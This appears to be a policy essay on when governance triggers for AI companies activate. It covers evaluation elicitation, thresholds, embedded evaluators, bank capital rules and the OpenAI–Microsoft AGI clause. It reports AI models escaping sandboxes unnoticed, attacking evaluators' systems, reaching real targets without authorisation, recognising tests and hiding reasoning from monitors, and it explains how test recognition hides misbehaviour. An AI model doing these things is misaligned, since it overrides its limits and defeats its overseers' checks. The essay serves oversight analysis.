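Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers rewrite the instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser, and let it reason for longer or try again after a failure. A score is usually a lower bound on ability, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time to reason or more attempts.

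Suppose a model finds a way into a computer system on 5% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. Its chance of getting in at least once in n attempts is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 40% in ten attempts and 92% in 50. If a rule activates at a 50% success rate, the company could honestly report a result above or below that threshold, depending on how many attempts it allows. An attacker who can make 50 attempts needs only one to work, so the 92% figure is the best guide to the danger.

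Refusals can also make a test understate a model's ability. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, measured how often models could escape from a simulated sandbox without setting off an alarm. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off refused to try in 64% of its runs. When it did try, it escaped unnoticed from the weakest sandbox 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures come from a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

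If the refusals were spread evenly, counting them as failures would cut the 45% score to about 16% (0.36 × 0.45), close to the older models' score, even though the model would be the same. A test of ability should leave refusals out, since a determined user may get past them.

Scores can also be too high if a model cheats. AISI once gave a model a hacking test that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. Testers therefore need to read what the model did as well as its score.

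Realistic tests carry risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave AI agents internet access during a hacking test because a real attacker would have it, and some agents used it to act against real targets. AISI reported the incident in August, paused its highest-risk hacking tests, and couldn't resume most of its testing until around the start of October. A trigger that relied on those tests would have had no new readings during the pause.

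### From a test to a working laboratory

No one can test directly whether a model would help a novice build a biological weapon, so developers use substitutes, such as exam questions, written plans and harmless laboratory exercises. The trial that led Anthropic to activate its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, for example, graded written plans.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical skills. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing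 a virus.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the core tasks that the researchers had assumed | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual completion of the core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Success at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Success at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. But the AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

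So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence that AI made no difference. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Whether that result should activate a rule depends on the standard of proof the rule sets. A rule that required proof that AI helps would not activate. A rule that applied unless the developer could rule out a doubling of success would activate, because the range includes 2, but it would not if the developer only had to rule out a tripling. If a rule refers only to "significant" help, the certifier has to choose the standard.

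The trial is relevant to the lower biology thresholds, such as Anthropic's for people with basic technical backgrounds and OpenAI's for novices. It covers mid-2025 models: Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and OpenAI's o3 and several others. GPT-5 became available partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few days. All of these models ran without safety filters.

This evidence does not overturn Anthropic's decision about Opus 4, because the company had concluded only that it could not rule out significant help, and the trial could not rule it out either. But the trial suggests that a model that greatly improves people's written plans may improve their lab work much less. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences.

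Some of the shortfall may come from participants not drawing out everything the models could do. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. More practised users might have learned more, although heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users.

The results are much weaker evidence about a whole weapons project, because Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and split the work into separate tasks. They also warn against treating their figures as a worst case or applying them to newer systems. Dario Amodei gave a reason for caution in an October 2026 reply, writing that Anthropic had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials" (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

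### Models that recognise tests

Some evaluations measure conduct instead of ability, such as whether a model will deceive its users or disable a monitor when it has the chance. Their results are informative only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

AISI found that in 96% of runs, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In the same body of work, according to 凤凰网科技, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. OpenAI found in its own tests that AI agents wrote down much less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching.

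A short formula shows how recognition can distort a test of conduct. Let s be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, a its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and b its rate when it doesn't:

observed rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs and never misbehaves in those runs, but misbehaves in a quarter of the rest. Testers would see misbehaviour in 1% of all test runs. If the model never suspected a test in ordinary use, it would misbehave 25% of the time there.

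These rates are invented, and AISI's finding does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. A model may consider whether it is being tested and then behave as usual. How often it suspects a test during real work also matters, because if it were suspicious 96% of the time there too, the test would be a fair sample of its conduct. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore also examined whether models can tell an evaluation from real use.

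A test of ability is less affected than a test of conduct when a model recognises that it is being tested. The model still has to find the software flaw or write the working code, so a success is good evidence of the ability. It might deliberately underperform, which would make a low score less reassuring. But good conduct in a test the model has recognised does not rule out even very bad conduct elsewhere.

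Models can make the opposite mistake and treat real events as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. Anthropic's testing partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet.

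### What METR could and could not confirm

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

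They were much less satisfied with the evidence about the models' intentions. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

The reassurance therefore depends on tests of ability, and it will stop being valid as the models improve. If poor elicitation has made the models look weaker than they are, it may already be invalid. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this risk among its limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

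In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

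"Plausible" is a useful answer if the next step is a closer look, but it is too indefinite for a court or a shareholders' meeting to act on. More testing may not settle such cases quickly, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Could a test miss a sudden jump?

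In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher biology threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that this kind of capability test would catch a sudden large jump in advance.

The doubt is reasonable, because small improvements can add up to a large one in a project with many steps. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and each is equally likely to work with a model's help.

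| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

If a model succeeds at each step 70% or 80% of the time, a test of the whole project would show little danger. One or two model generations later, the success rate for the whole project could be above half. Testing individual steps would give earlier warning, and in Hong and colleagues' trial the effect of AI was easier to see in the intermediate steps than in the final result. But even tests of every step can't predict how good the next model will be. Anthropic once tried to allow a margin for that by measuring effective compute, then found that it could not predict the margin with confidence.

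Tests are better at measuring a jump in capability once the new model exists. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model, announced in April 2026, was a step up from earlier ones, most clearly in multi-stage simulated attacks. AISI could measure the difference partly because it had been building harder tests since 2023. If every leading model already scores close to 100%, a test can't distinguish a small improvement from a huge one.

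Some evidence appears only after people start using a model. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it more widely as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic saw the most concerning behaviour later, while monitoring that internal use. A rule that accepts only pre-release test results would ignore such behaviour, so drafters should also count evidence from later use.

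### When the developer runs the test

A developer has good reasons to run its own evaluations. It has the earliest versions of the model, the training records and the staff who know how to get the most out of it. But if a high score would reduce its managers' power, they have a reason to try less hard to get one. The burdensome findings on Opus 4 and Astra don't show whether managers would do this, because those findings left the executives' power intact.

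Weak elicitation is a hard form of manipulation to prove. A company that allowed a model ten attempts instead of 50 could say that it was saving money, or that it used ten last year. It wouldn't have to falsify anything. But the same company would probably spend freely on elicitation for a coding benchmark it planned to advertise, so an inspector could compare its effort on the two tests.

Hong and colleagues' trial shows how to limit a sponsor's influence. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up. The researchers registered their main measure of success before participants began work, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. A developer could similarly commit to the tasks, the budget and the passing score before it tests a model.

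### What embedded evaluators can correct

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Both companies announced arrangements that autumn. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

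Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of their pilots, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further details.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
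| Access | Close to that of the company's risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publishing | No company veto, but Anthropic can redact any non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions, and must usually confirm what its staff say | OpenAI can request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |

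NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. But Transluce takes no payment for the work and can publicly report which requests OpenAI declined.

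Evaluators inside a company can correct several faults in a developer's own tests. They can check whether staff gave the model enough tools and time, and look for results that the company left out. They can also start testing before the model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the security incident involving Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

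Anthropic's hacking incidents show that outside scrutiny can help before the outsiders read anything. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

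Six people can also check very little of that number by themselves, since an equal split would give each of them about 80 million transcripts. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies (which METR itself discloses), and that Anthropic could revoke its authority at any time. Gyges is right that this falls well short of the independence the law requires of a financial auditor. But the missing transcripts count against the stronger claim that METR can't be a meaningful check at all.

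Even with better access for evaluators, the public may not be able to check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Embedded evaluators can make test results more trustworthy, but they can't stop a model from recognising a test or make a harmless laboratory exercise equivalent to a weapons project.

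Transluce's terms don't let it publish results on models that a company uses only internally, which may include the company's most capable model. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A trigger that relied on Transluce's published report could therefore fail to activate for a dangerous internal model that the committee already knew about.

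## Which triggers fire in time

An accurate measurement is of little use if it arrives after the company has grown far past the threshold. The lag between crossing a threshold and the rule taking effect has three parts: the time growth takes to show up over the measurement period, the delay before the company publishes the figure, and the phase-in the rule allows.

If a quantity doubles every d months and the three parts add up to L months, then by the time the rule takes effect the quantity will have reached this multiple of its threshold:

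overshoot = 2^(L ÷ d)

Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion (Wheatley 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). At that rate, revenue doubles about every 5.6 months, and a trigger with a 12-month lag would fire when revenue was about 4.4 times the threshold.

That was a slow quarter for Anthropic, whose revenue had grown by about 144% in the quarter before, according to Sacra, an investment-research firm. Lipschultz and Metz (2026) put revenue for the same quarter of 2025 at $787 million in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, so it grew almost 15-fold in a year. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year since it reached $1 billion annualised, but sevenfold a year since July 2025. The table shows the overshoot at three of these growth rates.

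| Lag | 45% a quarter | Sevenfold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 months | 2.7 times | 3.7 times | 4.6 times |
| 12 months | 4.4 times | 7 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 20 times | 49 times | 100 times |

### Where the months go

A rule based on the previous calendar year's revenue, like California's, can add more than a year of delay through its measurement period alone. When sales double every 5.6 months, a company's revenue for the past 12 months is about 52% of its current annual rate. The 12-month total therefore reaches the $500 million threshold about five months after the annual rate does. If the total is $499 million on 31 December, the rule doesn't apply for another year. By then sales are running at about $4.2 billion a year, more than eight times the threshold.

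The reporting delay is usually much shorter. Anthropic's third quarter ended on 30 September 2026, and it published a preliminary revenue figure two weeks later. Its registration statement of 26 October still lacked full accounts for the quarter. Mowshowitz thought 26 days was too short to prepare them, though some people accused the company of hiding them. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an amendment on 2 November included the full accounts and raised the growth figure to 47%. At 45% a quarter, the company would have grown by another 14% in the 33 days after the quarter ended.

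Drafters have the most control over the phase-in. The eight-month delay in Anthropic's charter allows growth of 2.7 times at the same rate. The EU gives companies much longer for older models. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, in March 2024. Because the model was on the market before August 2025, Anthropic has until August 2027, 41 months after the release, to comply with the EU's duties for it.

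### When Anthropic crossed seven thresholds

Anthropic has grown past most of the thresholds that drafters might choose, so its history shows when each would have activated a rule, though outsiders have to estimate most of the dates.

**Capital.** Amazon's last payment of $2.75 billion probably took Anthropic's total funding past $6 billion. *Amazon injects another $2.75 billion into startup founded by siblings* (Day and Metz, 2024) dates that payment to 27 March. Pulse 2.0's *Amazon Completes $4 Billion Investment In Anthropic* counts five funding deals worth $7.3 billion in the year to March 2024, or $4.55 billion without the payment. Anthropic had also raised roughly $1.2 billion by early 2023, which puts its total before the payment at a little under $6 billion.

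The definition of "raised" could have changed that date. Amazon had announced the investment in September 2023, so counting promised money would have made the crossing earlier. The South China Morning Post reports that Amazon had the right to pay the last part through a convertible note. If the board had not counted such notes until they converted into shares, the crossing would have come later.

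**Revenue.** InterCapital, an investment firm, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion at the end of that year. At a steady growth rate, it would have passed $500 million around September. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reports that actual revenue rose 12-fold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, which implies only about $380 million for 2024. A $500 million test based on calendar-year revenue would therefore have missed Anthropic in 2024 and caught it at the end of 2025.

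**Valuation.** Sacra records valuations of $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. If the valuation grew steadily between those dates, it would have passed $100 billion around June.

**Staff.** Fortune (2025) gives about 500 employees in late 2023 and 2,300 in December 2025, which implies that the 1,000th joined around November 2024. Latka, a company-data site, lists 630 employees in September 2024 and 1,097 in October. Latka probably counted employees differently in the two months, because a company is unlikely to grow by 74% in a month.

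**Training compute.** Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and Claude Opus 4 about 1.5 × 10²⁶. It calls the second figure speculative, with a likely range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so Opus 4 may not have crossed the higher threshold. The first figure is inferred from the model's benchmark scores, and estimates made this way are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If training compute doubles every six months, an error of that size shifts the estimated date of crossing a threshold by about seven months.

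The third column below gives the earliest date a rule could have used the reading, and the fourth adds Anthropic's eight-month phase-in to that date for every trigger.

| Threshold | When Anthropic crossed it | First usable reading | With an eight-month phase-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion raised | March 2024 (estimate) | March 2024 | November 2024 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | By March 2024 (estimate) | March 2024 | November 2024 |
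| $500 million in annual revenue | September 2024 by run rate, early 2025 by 12-month total (estimates) | January 2026, by calendar year | September 2026 |
| 1,000 staff | Autumn 2024 (estimate) | January 2025, from a year-end count | September 2025 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | May 2025 (speculative) | May 2025 | January 2026 |
| ASL-3 capability threshold | May 2025 (Anthropic could not rule it out) | May 2025 | January 2026 |
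| $100 billion valuation | June 2025 (estimate) | September 2025 | May 2026 |

Whether these dates are early enough depends on what the rule is for. Suppose it was meant to put outside oversight in place before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, because that was the first model for which the company couldn't rule out significant help with weapons. With the phase-in, only the $6 billion and 10²⁵ FLOP triggers would have met that deadline. Without the phase-in, the headcount trigger would also have met it, but the valuation trigger would have been more than three months late and the revenue trigger more than seven.

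The timing depends partly on where each threshold is set. Anthropic's 2024 sales would have exceeded a $100 million revenue threshold, activating it in January 2025, before Opus 4. But a lower threshold wouldn't shorten the wait between a crossing and the first usable reading. That wait was about 16 months for revenue, counted from when the run rate crossed the threshold, and almost nothing for capital. Measuring revenue over the past 12 months and checking it every quarter would have shortened the wait, and the $500 million threshold could have activated around April 2025.

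Training compute can give warning before a developer crosses the threshold, because the developer plans a run before starting it. If training takes 65 days and testing another two months, a rule that activates when the developer commits to the run gives outsiders about four months' warning before release. A capability trigger cannot activate until there is a model to test.

Some consequences also take longer to put into practice than others. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards the day it released Opus 4, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust took about 17 months to use its right to elect a board majority. An earlier trigger can leave more time for such delays, but it can't ensure that trustees use their powers.

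### A laboratory with nothing to sell

In April 2025, Safe Superintelligence was below most of these thresholds, including those for capital, revenue, valuation and staff. By then it had raised about $3 billion and reached a $32 billion valuation, with no product and at most a few dozen employees.

A revenue trigger could be slow even after a laboratory like this began selling. If it launched a product in January and made sales at $5 billion a year, it would pass $500 million in about five weeks, but California's full duties would not apply until the following January.

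A lower capital threshold, such as $1 billion, would have worked much better. It would have covered Safe Superintelligence in September 2024, when the company raised its first $1 billion about three months after its founding. It would have covered Anthropic by mid-2023, when Anthropic's annual revenue was in the tens of millions of dollars. Acting that early may be acceptable if the trigger only requires extra reporting, but it is harder to justify taking board seats from founders at that stage.

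A training-compute trigger could also cover a laboratory without revenue. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $3 billion would buy the compute for about 40 final training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. But Epoch AI's list of large models includes only those that developers have disclosed, and none are from Safe Superintelligence. Outsiders would therefore depend on the laboratory to report a secret run. Even if it did, California would impose only its basic duties, without civil penalties, because the laboratory has too little revenue.

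### Why fixed lines drift

A threshold that fits the industry when drafters write it may not fit a few years later. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027 and over 200 at the start of 2030, so their number would double about every 13 months. If the leading developers keep doubling their training compute every six months, their largest runs will grow 64-fold over the same three years. Most models above 10²⁶ FLOP would then be far behind the leaders.

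Better methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute. If the compute needed halves every eight months, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later, which is well below the US threshold but still above the EU's.

Falling prices have a similar effect on dollar thresholds. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra. If a company halved its prices every year, it could sell twice as much work each year without any rise in revenue, so a $500 million threshold would allow more and more AI activity below it.

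Headcount is following the same trend. Anthropic's staff grew less than fivefold between late 2023 and the end of 2025, while its annualised revenue grew more than a hundredfold. Revenue per employee rose from about $170,000 to over $4 million. Epoch AI cautions that this ratio varies a lot between industries, but that variation doesn't easily explain the change within one company.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 show AI taking over part of the company's engineering and research. In an October securities filing, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. It also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

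The amount of code is a poor measure of useful work, since AI can produce a lot of code that nobody needs. By that measure, 22 engineers in 2026 could do what 1,000 did in 2024. But even if the real gain was only a tenth as large, about 220 engineers would be enough, which is still far below a 1,000-person threshold.

### Which way each variable errs

A trigger can activate too early or too late, and drift can make either error worse.

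| Variable | Usual timing | What happens to a fixed line |
|---|---|---|
| Capital raised | Early, because companies raise money before spending it | More false alarms as funding rounds grow |
| Valuation | Early in a boom, late between funding rounds | More false alarms as investors put more money into AI |
| Revenue | Late | More misses as AI work gets cheaper |
| Headcount | Late | More misses as AI replaces staff |
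| Training compute | Early, if the rule counts planned runs | More false alarms and more misses |
| Research spending | Early, if the rule counts budgets | More misses as research gets cheaper |
| Capability evaluation | On time at best | Little drift, if the threshold describes a fixed danger |
| Calendar date | Late if growth beats the forecast, early if it falls short | The date stays fixed, so the error depends on the forecast |

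A capital trigger fires early only at a company that raises outside money. Google DeepMind can get its funding from its parent company, so the trigger might never fire there. Capital thresholds can also quickly become trivial to exceed. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in May 2026, more than ten times the threshold in its charter.

A private company's latest valuation can be months old. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in its February 2026 round and $965 billion in its May round. Even with no reporting delay or phase-in, a $400 billion trigger would have activated only at the May round, at 2.4 times its threshold, because there was no new price between the rounds.

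For a trigger based on research spending, the main choice is whether to count planned spending. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. A rule based only on last year's total could leave the company spending several times the threshold before the rule applied. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute avoids this by also counting what a company plans to spend.

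### Banks that failed soon after the trigger

US bank regulators have used automatic triggers since the early 1990s. Under a system called prompt corrective action, they must take stricter measures as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what would remain for shareholders after the bank paid its debts. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If one measure of capital falls to 2% of assets or less, regulators generally have to close the bank within 90 days.

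The system was meant to limit losses to the fund that insures deposits. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, examined how it worked from the start of 2006 to September 2010:

- 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse, and 270 of them failed.
- Another 25 banks failed without activating the trigger at all.
- Nearly half of the failures came after two or fewer quarters of undercapitalisation.
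- Of the 270 banks that activated the trigger and failed, 40% skipped the first stage and entered at a more serious one.

The fund's median loss was 27.7% of assets for banks that activated the trigger before failing and 29.1% for those that didn't. After controlling for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had activated the trigger, but the difference was not statistically significant.

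The trigger was late mainly because a bank's capital doesn't fall until the bank recognises a loss. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and $8 million of capital, and borrowers stop paying on $10 million of its loans. Its capital stays at $8 million at first. If the bank writes off $5 million two quarters later, its capital drops to $3 million, or about 3.2% of its remaining assets, so the bank can go straight from looking healthy to being undercapitalised.

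Other figures showed problems earlier. In the third quarter of 2007, bad loans made up 2.2% of assets at the banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, compared with 0.8% at similar healthy banks. *The Use of Capital Ratios to Trigger Intervention in Problem Banks* (1996) warned that a capital trigger would tend to activate the rule only after examiners had found the problem.

*Fixing prompt corrective action* makes the harsher criticism that failed banks caused higher average losses in the crisis than before the system existed. But the crisis could have raised losses under any rule, so this doesn't show that the trigger made things worse. Regulators also told GAO that the closure rule helped state officials shut failing banks despite strong pressure to wait.

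Like a bank's capital, an AI company's revenue is a late signal. The company has to train a model, test it, release it and find customers before the model's abilities show up in sales. Capital raised and planned training compute come much earlier.

Regulators didn't always act early when they had early warning, however. Most of the failed banks that GAO reviewed had been on regulators' watch lists, for a median of 631 days before failure. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, about 28% faced no enforcement action outside the capital system until their last 90 days. GAO recommended that regulators consider extra triggers that would require them to act sooner. According to Federal Financial Analytics, a consultancy, regulators still hadn't added any when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023.

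## Who declares the trigger met, and whether the rule survives

Bank regulators often saw trouble long before they acted, and a rule for AI companies could stall in the same way. The rule has no effect until the certifier finds that its condition is met and other people accept the finding. Until then, the people bound by the rule can work to get it changed.

### The doctor's letter

State laws on springing powers of attorney are designed to ensure that someone can always certify that the trigger has been met. The Michigan Compiled Laws, for example, provide a fallback if the person the principal chose is unable or unwilling to decide. The Utah Legislature also gave the chosen certifier a right to obtain the principal's medical information.

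Despite these laws, a bank may not trust the certificate. MassMutual's *Preventing financial power of attorney challenges* warns that an institution may question the doctor's diagnosis or how recent it is. A lawyer writing in Lawyer Monthly (2022) reported that some local financial institutions refuse springing powers altogether because they don't want to be caught in a legal dispute.

The certifier also needs access to the facts. In a comment on Illinois Bar Journal's *Putting Spring in Your POAs* (2013), a lawyer described an elderly client whose power of attorney would make the lawyer her agent only once a doctor certified that she could not manage her affairs. A con man won her trust. She would not let the lawyer step in, and the lawyer didn't know who her doctors were, so could not get the certificate. The con man disappeared with her jewellery and much of her money. The lawyer believed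 that a power of attorney that took effect immediately would have prevented most of the losses.

Many lawyers therefore advise clients to sign powers that take effect at once. Immediate effect is the default almost everywhere in the United States, according to *Financial Powers of Attorney*, by Odom, McDonald and Underwood. Florida's statute makes springing powers signed since October 2011 ineffective, with narrow exceptions. Some scholars object that an immediate power makes fraud easier, since the agent holds it for years before anyone needs it.

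Odom and colleagues describe a compromise in which the principal signs an immediately effective power of attorney, but a lawyer keeps the document until an agreed event occurs. The lawyer still has to judge whether the event has happened, but the bank sees only an ordinary power of attorney. An AI company could similarly issue the shares that carry board votes at the start and leave them with an independent holder. Nobody would then need the founders' cooperation to create the new votes when the trigger was met.

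### The AGI clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft

For years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI was found to have achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The two companies first changed the test for AGI, then changed who would certify that it had been met, and finally removed the main consequences of meeting it. The companies disclosed some of these terms, but others are known only from press reports.

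| Date | Test | Who decided | How the terms are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's statements, and the contract itself |
| 2023 | An added test based on potential profits | OpenAI's board, using a method Microsoft approved | Press reports |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | The companies' announcement |
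| February 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | The companies' joint statement |
| April 2026 | None for the revenue share | Nobody | The companies' announcement, which doesn't mention AGI |

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI later explained on its website that its board would determine when it had attained AGI, and that the licences excluded such a system (quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*). The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*,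 2026).

This let OpenAI raise money from Microsoft without promising it the most powerful technology OpenAI might ever build. But it also let OpenAI cut Microsoft off by making a declaration. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would do so too early.

The definition was also hard to apply. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises the question of whether anyone could measure a system's economically valuable work before employers used it. If a system could do 60% of jobs but employers used it for 5%, each side could have cited the figure that suited it.

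Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, and its contract with OpenAI reportedly gained a second test, "Sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. The board could decide this before the AI had earned the money, but Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding.

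Reports put the total at about $100 billion, of which Microsoft's share was $92 billion. California Insider describes a Microsoft memo, discussed at the trial, under which that share would rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation. Four 20% increases alone would take it to about $191 billion, so the threshold would rise while OpenAI's models improved.

The new test gave the parties a number to argue about and gave Microsoft some protection from a sudden declaration. But it replaced a capability with a financial proxy, and potential profits depend on prices, competitors and chip costs as well as what a model can do. They also depend on how far ahead the forecaster looks, since a product expected to make $10 billion in profit a year needs ten years to reach $100 billion. OpenAI was still losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true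 definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

**The October 2025 version.** By mid-2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure, and Microsoft was reportedly withholding it to get rid of the AGI clause. The negotiators discussed replacing AGI as the trigger with "artificial superintelligence", which would have been reached later. Altman was suggesting that AGI was close, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, thought a better test was whether the world economy was growing by 10% a year.

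OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). If the panel confirmed it, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. These terms made the declaration more trustworthy and reduced what depended on it.

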